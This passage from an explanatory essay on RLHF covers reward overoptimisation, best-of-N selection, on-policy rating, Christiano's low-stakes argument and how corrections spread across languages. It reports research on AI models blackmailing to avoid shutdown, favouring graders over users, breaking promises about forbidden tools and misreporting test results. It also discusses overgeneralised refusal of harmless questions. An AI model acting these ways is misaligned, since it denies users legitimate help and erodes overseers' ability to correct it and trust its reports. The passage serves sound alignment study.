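or zero if this is negative. It is exactly 1 in the example with a one-point advantage. In the example with rare flattering answers it is zero at β = 1 and 1.21 at β = 2, although the average agreeing answer scores lower than the average correction. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the one trained with this penalty is the closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF policy. It does not remove the starting policy's own 10% agreement.

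The paper proves this result but does not test the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman had found in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward score reduces sycophancy when the score is used to choose the best of several answers. In practice, agreement is hard to detect because it can be implicit or come through selective framing. Training also optimises the policy against the detector, so the policy may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Someone must notice the fault before anyone can penalise it.

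### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation can reduce true quality even when the raters have no bias. Measuring this with human raters is expensive because they would have to rate outputs from many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

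They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d),

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d).

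The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, a sets how fast true quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the errors overtake the improvement. The peak is at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gold score would fall to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its prediction at 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

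Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation against the reward model, though its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

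At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far from it, much like ending training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

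Simple random noise cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores one point higher then has an expected quality half a point higher. The reward model overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall requires either less well-behaved noise or another cause, such as a relationship between score and quality that breaks down for unusual outputs.

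In this experiment, the gold model never mislabelled a pair, because its scores counted as the truth. The decline therefore comes only from the smaller models' failure to reproduce those scores. With human ratings, errors that the raters share would be an additional problem, and a gold score could not reveal them.

DPO and similar methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4 has its own biases, so these win rates measure true quality less accurately than the word "gold" suggests.

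### Choosing the best of many answers

The problem is easy to quantify for best-of-N sampling. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a prompt are good and score 1, one in 1,000 is bad but mistakenly scores 1.2 under the reward model, and the rest are mediocre and score 0. Best-of-N sampling returns a good answer if the N draws include at least one good answer and no bad ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N.

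| Answers drawn | Chance that the selected answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

A reward model that judges 99.9% of answers correctly is very useful for picking the best of N = 50 sampled answers, but useless at N = 10,000. The scores of the chosen answers keep rising as N grows, so the problem can't be detected from the scores alone.

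Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this decline is a general risk once N passes a threshold. They also prove a limit on every method that has only the starting policy and an imperfect reward model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let C\* be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the answers of the policy π that one would like to match. The coverage ratio of the previous section takes the maximum of this quantity instead of the average. For any C\* of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there are cases in which a method's average true reward falls short by at least

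¼ × √(C\* × ε²).

If the desired policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, C\* is 100. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the shortfall can then be at least 0.25 points, however much computing power the developer uses.

Their alternative to best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises a large C\* directly. It aims for the policy

π(y) = π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − t)/c),

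where c is the strength of the penalty and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, whereas in RLHF it grows exponentially with the score. The method draws many answers and accepts or rejects them at random so that the accepted ones approximately follow this formula.

In the example above, setting c to 0.05 puts the threshold at about 0.51. The method then returns a good answer 98.6% of the time and the bad one 1.4%. Drawing more candidates only brings the rates closer to these figures. The developer still has to choose c sensibly, since the method would select the bad answer every time if c were below 0.0002.

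Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right penalty, the guarantee for their pessimistic method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. In experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while their method's accuracy levelled off. The method helps protect against rare outputs with inflated scores, but it would do little about fault 4, because agreeing answers are common and the reward model accurately reflects the raters' preference for them.

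### Rating the situations a policy creates

Keeping the policy close to its starting point also limits how much it can improve. The alternative is on-policy sampling, in which people rate outputs drawn from the current version of the policy. Robotics researchers worked out much of the theory behind this before RLHF existed, while studying systems that learn by imitating an expert.

A policy that learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver gets very few examples of the car about to leave the road, because the driver seldom gets into that situation. When the policy makes a small mistake, it reaches a position absent from the recordings, makes a larger mistake there, and drifts further. If a drive has T decisions and the policy's error rate is ε in the situations the driver encounters, the policy can make up to about εT² mistakes. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, a policy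 that never recovers from its first mistake would make about 5 mistakes per drive on average. If one mistake did not lead to others, the average would be 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, address this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

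1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy to imitate the expert's actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, including any mistakes.
3. The expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the combined data.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

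The car now has examples of how to return to the road from the positions it gets into. In early rounds, the expert can also take control some of the time, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

The improved guarantee measures ε in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now start with the expert making all T decisions and hand them to the policy one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds at most u times the policy's error rate at that step, so the total is

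extra cost ≤ u × T × ε.

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost is of order εT. If a wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT².

DAgger needs an expert who can label any situation the policy reaches. It also needs roughly T rounds, or more when each round contains only a few drives. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The ε in the guarantee is the error of the best policy in the class on all the collected situations, so more rounds will not help if no policy in the class can imitate the expert. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

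The assistant's tool-using sessions resemble the drive more than a single chat answer does. If the assistant misreads one test result, its next steps start from that mistake. Ratings of sessions that went well would contain little about how to recover. However, a preference comparison provides less information than DAgger's expert, who supplies the right action.

### Comparisons that become more informative

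On-policy comparisons can also make learning much faster. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied a version of DPO that collects a new batch of comparisons from the latest policy in each round. The first batch moves the policy towards the target. The new policy then produces more of the outputs that distinguish nearby candidates from the target, so the next batch of comparisons is more useful and moves the policy closer still.

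Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the features that matter, and let ε now be the acceptable distance from the target policy. In the worst case, a developer who draws every comparison from the starting policy needs a number of the order of

C/ε².

With on-policy sampling, each batch must be at least of order C and at least of order R²/ε², where R limits how far the starting policy can be from the target. The number of rounds then grows only as log(R/ε). With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and minor factors, one fixed sample would need a million comparisons, while four on-policy rounds of 10,000 would need 40,000. If the batches were much smaller than C, the first update might not improve coverage and the process could fail to start.

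Kim and colleagues prove this for a class of policies that share a fixed list of features and include the target policy, and for raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. On-policy training also did better in their language-model experiments, improving steadily from round to round. But the policy converges to whatever the source of the comparisons prefers. If raters prefer agreement with false statements, on-policy sampling reaches the most agreeable policy sooner.

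Repeated rounds can also strengthen the tilt unintentionally. If each round penalises divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original one, the exponential factors multiply. Four rounds at β = 1 with the same reward then equal one round at β = 4, which raises false agreement from 10% to 86% in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the original policy as the reference, or subtracting from the reward the part that the policy already learned in earlier rounds.

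### The low-stakes argument

On-policy sampling still leaves a delay, since the policy acts in new situations before anyone has rated its behaviour there. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argues that this delay is acceptable when no small group of decisions matters much. He calls a setting low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, the policy may do badly for a while when users start asking about something new, but retraining corrects it before the harm adds up.

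The formal goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model of similar ability, to be at most of order

ρ × k × √T.

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of one output can make to expected utility, if the system behaves as an aligned model would from then on.
- k is the delay in decisions between the newest data used in training and the first decision the retrained model makes.

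The total loss can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the total loss can grow only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

Christiano reaches this goal in two steps. The first starts with an aligned model making every decision, then replaces its decisions with the real system's, one at a time from the beginning. Each replacement changes expected utility by the difference between the two outputs at that step, and these differences add up to the total loss. Ross and colleagues use the same method in their proof, with u in the role of ρ. The second step uses a result from online learning, the theory of systems that keep learning while they make decisions. If the loss function is convex and training uses accurate estimates of each output's utility, the sum of the differences grows no faster than √T.

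Fault 1 of the invented assistant, its refusal of harmless chemistry questions, suits this argument well because raters see plenty of the refusals and recognise them. The refusals do real harm until retraining fixes them, but the harm is spread thinly across users and it ends. If retraining takes a week, the assistant refuses another 140,000 harmless questions in the meantime (20,000 a day for seven days), which takes up about 4,700 hours of users' time at two minutes per refusal. If each weekly retraining removes only half the remaining refusals, the total approaches 280,000 refusals.

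The general guarantee is much weaker than this example because it has to allow for every possible fault. At a million answers a day, a week's delay makes k 7 million. Ignoring the unstated constant, ρk√T is then larger than the worst possible loss, ρT, for the first 134,000 years. Treating each week's answers as one big decision gives a better bound. The loss is then at most about √52, or seven, weeks of entirely wrong answers after a year, and about 23 weeks after ten years. Even this bound is far from reassuring, so the argument is more useful in practice for explaining how retraining limits harm than for the bound itself.

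### What the low-stakes argument assumes

The argument assumes a correct objective. In fault 4, fresh ratings keep rewarding agreement, so retraining reproduces the error. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true utility of each decision, partly because some consequences take years to appear. He would settle for a system that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people can know at the time. He also wanted to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, which he leaves unsolved, so a bad objective is not a flaw in his reasoning.

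A reader who later returned to the post wrote that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem. That seems too optimistic because raters still prefer some wrong answers. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, which fits the claim that people can reverse such faults, but users' ratings had helped cause the sycophancy.

The √T result also requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Christiano replies that poor optimisation would hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory method would have to show anyway that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He adds that the experiments he knew of were consistent with the theory, and that he would change his mind if others contradicted it. His expectation that the theory will hold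 for neural networks is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about how they behave rather than a proof.

The standard result compares the system with one fixed model, but the aligned model in the argument improves along with the system. Christiano expects similar bounds to hold for a changing model, and would also accept a comparison with the single best aligned model at the end of training.

Errors may also be correlated, because every copy of the assistant uses the same policy. Between two retrainings, a single fault can affect all the answers of one kind. The product ρk allows for this by treating the whole period as potentially bad, and Christiano says the bound is meaningful only if that much damage is small compared with everything at stake. He also warns that harm can build up through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. Retraining would not correct those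 changes, since a rater who does not understand a change cannot mark it as bad.

The developer must also be able to learn from the decisions that matter. Rating a random 0.3% of answers still gives a fair estimate of the average loss, but it weakens the √T guarantee by a factor of about 18 (1/√0.003). The developer would wait about a month for a first example of a wrong drug dose (fault 2), which is longer than the week of retraining. Retraining on chats would not affect the misreported test results (fault 3), however long it continued.

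The argument fails if even one decision is irreversible. If an agent could disable its own retraining or take control of resources that people need to stop it, ρ would be as large as everything at stake, and the bound would permit a total loss on the first day. Christiano excludes such cases by definition and treats them as the other half of the alignment problem. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he called the low-stakes case a warm-up problem and said he was setting aside fast-acting catastrophes to work on it.

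Whether a setting counts as low-stakes also depends on whose losses people are willing to average. The developer could still retrain the assistant after seventy wrong drug doses a week, but a patient who takes one may be permanently harmed.

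## How a correction spreads to situations that were never rated

Retraining on fresh ratings corrects the policy in situations that reach the raters. Most situations never reach them, and the policy's behaviour in those depends on how far the correction spreads. Because the same parameters produce all of the policy's outputs, the correction can reach the unrated cases that need it, miss some of them, or go too far and change answers that were already right (overgeneralisation). The same ratings could lead to any of these outcomes. This problem is separate from the reward model's extrapolation, because even a policy trained on perfectly correct scores can misbehave on prompts outside its training.

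### How an update reaches other prompts

A very simple policy is enough to show the mechanism. It describes each prompt x by a list of features φ(x), multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds that it will refuse to answer. A training step on a rated prompt x adds some multiple s of that prompt's features to the weights. The log-odds on any other prompt x′ then change by

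s × φ(x) · φ(x′),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the products. If x′ has no features in common with x, nothing changes. For a neural network the formula holds approximately for a small update, with φ(x) now listing how strongly the log-odds on x respond to each parameter.

One example is fault 1, the invented assistant's refusal of harmless chemistry questions. Suppose the policy detects whether a prompt names a dangerous substance (weight 2), names a disease (weight 2) or asks how to hurt somebody (weight 3). Raters see only harmless questions about bleach, and training lowers the log-odds of refusing them by 5.

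| Prompt | Features present | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why must bleach and ammonia not be mixed? (rated) | Substance | 88% | 5% |
| How should a school store acid? | Substance | 88% | 5% |
| How does anthrax spread among cattle? | Disease | 88% | 88% |
| A request for help poisoning a neighbour with bleach | Substance, harm | 99% | 50% |

Although every rating was correct, the policy still refuses the anthrax question and now complies with half of the poisoning requests. If raters had also compared answers to poisoning requests, training could have raised the weight on harm from 3 to 8, and the policy would again refuse 99% of them. Correcting the refusal of the anthrax question would require ratings of answers to that question, or a feature that it shares with the bleach question.

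A policy's features depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' intended values before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

### English training and other languages

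Languages are convenient for testing whether a correction spreads, because a developer can train in one and measure the effect in another. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early success in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They had the models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt, and measured how often an automatic classifier labeled at least one of the 25 continuations toxic.

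| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their trainable parameters to save computing power. All six models produced somewhat less fluent text afterwards.

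The correction spreads across languages because they share parts of the network. A neuron in these models responds to a certain pattern in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely. Using English examples, the researchers found 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. Toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons, and several of the neurons promoted related words in several languages at once. Turning the 36 neurons down by hand cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After the English training, these neurons were less active in every language. In terms of the simple formula, toxic prompts in different languages have features in common.

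Refusing harmful requests seems to transfer less reliably. Li, Yong and Bach noted that earlier studies had found little transfer for that task, and later results are mixed. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO to retrain two Llama 3.1 models in which other developers had deliberately disabled refusals. The researchers always made a refusal the preferred response, then tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages.

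| Share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Before | English training only | Training in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion model, average | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 70-billion model, Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| 8-billion model, average | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 8-billion model, Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

For the larger model, English training removed most of the fault, but the model still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the Slovenian requests. Someone who saw only the average of 5.1% would not have noticed this. The 12-language training set was also 12 times as large, so some of its advantage may come from the extra examples.

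The smaller model performed worse than the table suggests. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may have learned from the all-English examples that a right answer should be in English. If so, the correction spread to the harmful requests but also generalized too far in the same training run.

A correction can also spread better in one direction than the other. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on Latvian left harmful answers to 35% of the English requests, whereas training only on English left harmful answers to 6.2% of the Latvian ones, slightly less than the 8.1% after training on Latvian. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 35% and 6.2% is large. The experiment may also overstate how well corrections spread in general. The original models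 had refused harmful requests in all these languages, though less reliably in some, so the training may have restored an old ability more than it spread a new one.

Languages with less training data may fare much worse. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili by looking at models' internal values. They took the average difference between the values for harmful and safe English prompts as the English refusal direction, written r below, and computed the same difference q for another language. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is

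(r · q) / (r · r).

If r is (2, 0) and q is (0.1, 3), the share is 0.2/4, or 5%. Here the model separates harmful from safe prompts quite strongly in the second language, but in a direction almost unrelated to refusal in English. In the main results, the share was below 10%, and often negative, in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. These results are a reason to expect unsafe answers in these languages, but Oppong and colleagues did not measure whether the models went on to answer the harmful prompts.

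### Two goals that fit the same training

A correction can fail to carry over to new situations even if the feedback is right on every training example. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

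"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, so adding more such levels cannot separate them. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin 59% of the time. This is weak evidence that the agent learned to seek the coin, since a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time and the coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end.

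In the original experiment, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But 2% is not a general rule. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this failure as a policy competently pursuing an unintended goal even though the feedback in training was correct. If two settings of a network's parameters do equally well on the training data, the one that training produces depends on the kinds of solution the network tends to learn and on chance, such as its random starting values. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following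 an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was repeatedly penalised, although it could observe the penalties. They also count InstructGPT as an example, because it gave informative answers even when these were harmful.

For the invented assistant, the equivalent of moving the coin is to rate situations where the intended behaviour and its likely substitutes lead to different answers. If raters only see the assistant report successful tests as successful, "report what happened" and "report success" fit their ratings equally well. Rating a few sessions with failed tests would distinguish the two, provided the raters could see the tool's log.

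### Faults that remain outside the usual tests

A developer who finds a fault will usually train against it and then repeat the test that exposed it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can mislead. It builds on an earlier discovery that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may go on to lie, praise Nazis or give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to nearly zero. Adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string made the rate about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

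That is only about three answers in 800, from two of the eight questions, which is thin evidence on its own. The effect was much larger when one training set mixed good and bad examples. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the questions that carried the coding instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even with 90% insecure code. In another test, the researchers trained it on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. None of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

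All of this training consisted of imitating example answers, and the researchers had planted the fault themselves. But they note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 after training with human feedback. More generally, behaviour can survive safety training if it is tied to a condition that never occurs during that training.

Anthropic found a less artificial case in its own models. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas where, for example, an AI agent with access to company email could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Some did so, including Claude 4. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the main cause was that safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. This is the same gap in the sampling frame as in fault 3.

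The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated transcripts of dilemmas very similar to the test, in all of which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misaligned behaviour over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

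A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, and much less like the test, produced the same improvement. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on near-copies of the test. This is encouraging evidence that a correction can spread to situations very different from the training examples. It is harder to attribute the improvement to the principles, because the answers had also been improved over several rounds. Leaving out the final rewrite, in which Claude brought each answer into line with the principles, pushed the rate back up to 19%.

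When ordinary chat prompts included descriptions of tools, misaligned behaviour in the agent tests fell faster during reinforcement learning, even though the assistant never needed the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic dilemmas similar to the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they did not think of.

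### The grader and the user

Just as the CoinRun agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin, a language model could learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what the user wants. These two goals lead to the same answer nearly all the time during training, so a model that had learned the unintended goal would pass most tests for the intended one.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, devised a way to tell these apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. The second copy's documents have the preferences the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming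 tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of the first style in copy 1 − rate of the first style in copy 2.

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the user has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. If copy 1 uses the first style 80% of the time and copy 2 uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50. The documents discuss both styles in both copies, so greater familiarity with a style does not by itself produce a gap.

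The researchers applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, whether against users or against OpenAI's leadership, tended to grow during training. Gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. In a further test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended strongly on whether its documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or completed tasks, but this mattered much less early in training.

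The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. For an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the average gap on one coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. But the o3 run targeted capabilities and used no safety training, so it does not show how much ordinary human ratings cause this behavior, or how much of it remains in a released product. If a model behaves this way, new ratings may teach it more about what the grader likes without changing the underlying tendency.

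### The goblins in ChatGPT

A well-documented case of a reward that spread too far comes from OpenAI's models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first saw the pattern clearly, as a rise in the words "goblin" and "gremlin", in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

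With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures, and this time OpenAI checked where they occurred. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

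The instruction alone could explain some of that. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as creature words became more common with the instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The simple refusal policy suggests a possible reason. Raising the log-odds of a rare word by 0.7 roughly doubles its frequency, whether it starts at one response in 100 or one in 10,000. If the update changes parameters that both conditions use, creature words will increase by a similar proportion in both, though the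 absolute increase will be much larger where they were already more common.

A feedback loop then made the habit worse. Playful answers earned high rewards, and some of them happened to mention creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often during training. OpenAI used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

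OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for transfer is good, if not conclusive. Parallel increases in both conditions could in principle have another common cause, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a training run that differed only in this reward. The stronger point may be that this harmless fault lasted long enough to carry over into a new model, even though it was visible to every user and easy to count with a text search.

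### Refusing too much

Overgeneralised refusals do more damage than goblins, and fault 1 may be the result of an earlier correction. Suppose that before safety training the assistant refuses 2% of harmless questions about bleach and 12% of requests for help poisoning somebody with it. Raters see only the poisoning requests and prefer refusals. Training raises the log-odds of refusing these requests by 6, so the assistant now refuses 98% of them. In the simple policy, half of that increase comes from the feature "asks how to hurt somebody" and half from "names a dangerous substance". The harmless questions have only the second feature, so their log-odds of refusal rise by 3 and the assistant now refuses 29% of them.

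To measure this, a developer has to report refusal rates on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. On a test made up only of harmful requests, a policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Krasnodębska and colleagues always used a refusal as the preferred answer in training, and their main score counted only harmful answers. They also checked general knowledge and the quality of answers to 50 everyday requests per language, such as rephrasing a text. Those checks would reveal a model that had stopped working, but nothing in such requests looks dangerous, so the checks would probably miss a model that had started refusing harmless questions about bleach.

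How common each kind of prompt is also matters. Suppose the invented assistant receives 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless chemistry questions a day. New safety training raises refusals of the harmful requests from 90% to 99% and refusals of the chemistry questions from 1% to 5%. The assistant now refuses 90 more harmful requests and 800 more harmless questions a day. On two test sets of equal size, the change would look favorable, because it gains nine percentage points on one and loses four on the other. Whether it is worth making depends on how bad the 90 answers would have been.

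A model can also refuse the right requests but word its refusals poorly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the widely used open models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, giving harmful answers to at most 2% of harmful requests in any language. But it almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever language the user had written in. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods of training against toxic language can also suppress legitimate dialect, mixtures of languages and the ways people talk about their own identity.

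### Predicting the spread and testing it

How far a correction spreads to other languages is partly predictable. Li, Yong and Bach took 200 toxic sentences in each language and checked how often mGPT's internal representation of a sentence was closest to that of its English translation. English training reduced toxicity more in languages where this happened more often. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, on which mGPT had trained least. A developer can run this check before collecting any ratings.

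Other studies support this. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that detoxification transferred better between languages with similar scripts and for languages with a larger share of the original training data. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traced the internal pathways that models use when they respond safely. Languages that shared more of these pathways with widely used languages were safer to begin with, and lost more of their safety when the researchers blocked the pathways. This makes it more likely that the shared pathways cause safe behavior to spread between languages.

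A developer can't tell from any of this whether a correction made in chat will reach sessions with tools. The developer has to test that directly, using whole kinds of situation that were left out of training. If the developer splits the chemistry questions at random into training and test prompts, the test can show only that the correction reaches more chemistry questions. It would be better to train on questions about cleaning products and test on medicines, fireworks and animal diseases. The test should include harmful requests on each subject, to check that the assistant still refuses them. Some test prompts should also carry cues from the situations in which the fault first appeared, such as the coding format that Dubiński and colleagues used.

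When a developer tests how widely a correction spreads, the sample size is the number of kinds of situation tested. Suppose a correction works in all of ten held-out kinds, chosen at random from those the developer cares about. The 95% upper limit on the share of kinds where it fails is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, even if each kind contains 1,000 prompts. If the correction fails on one kind and the developer adds ratings from it, that kind is no longer held out, so a later success on it is not evidence that the correction works on the others.

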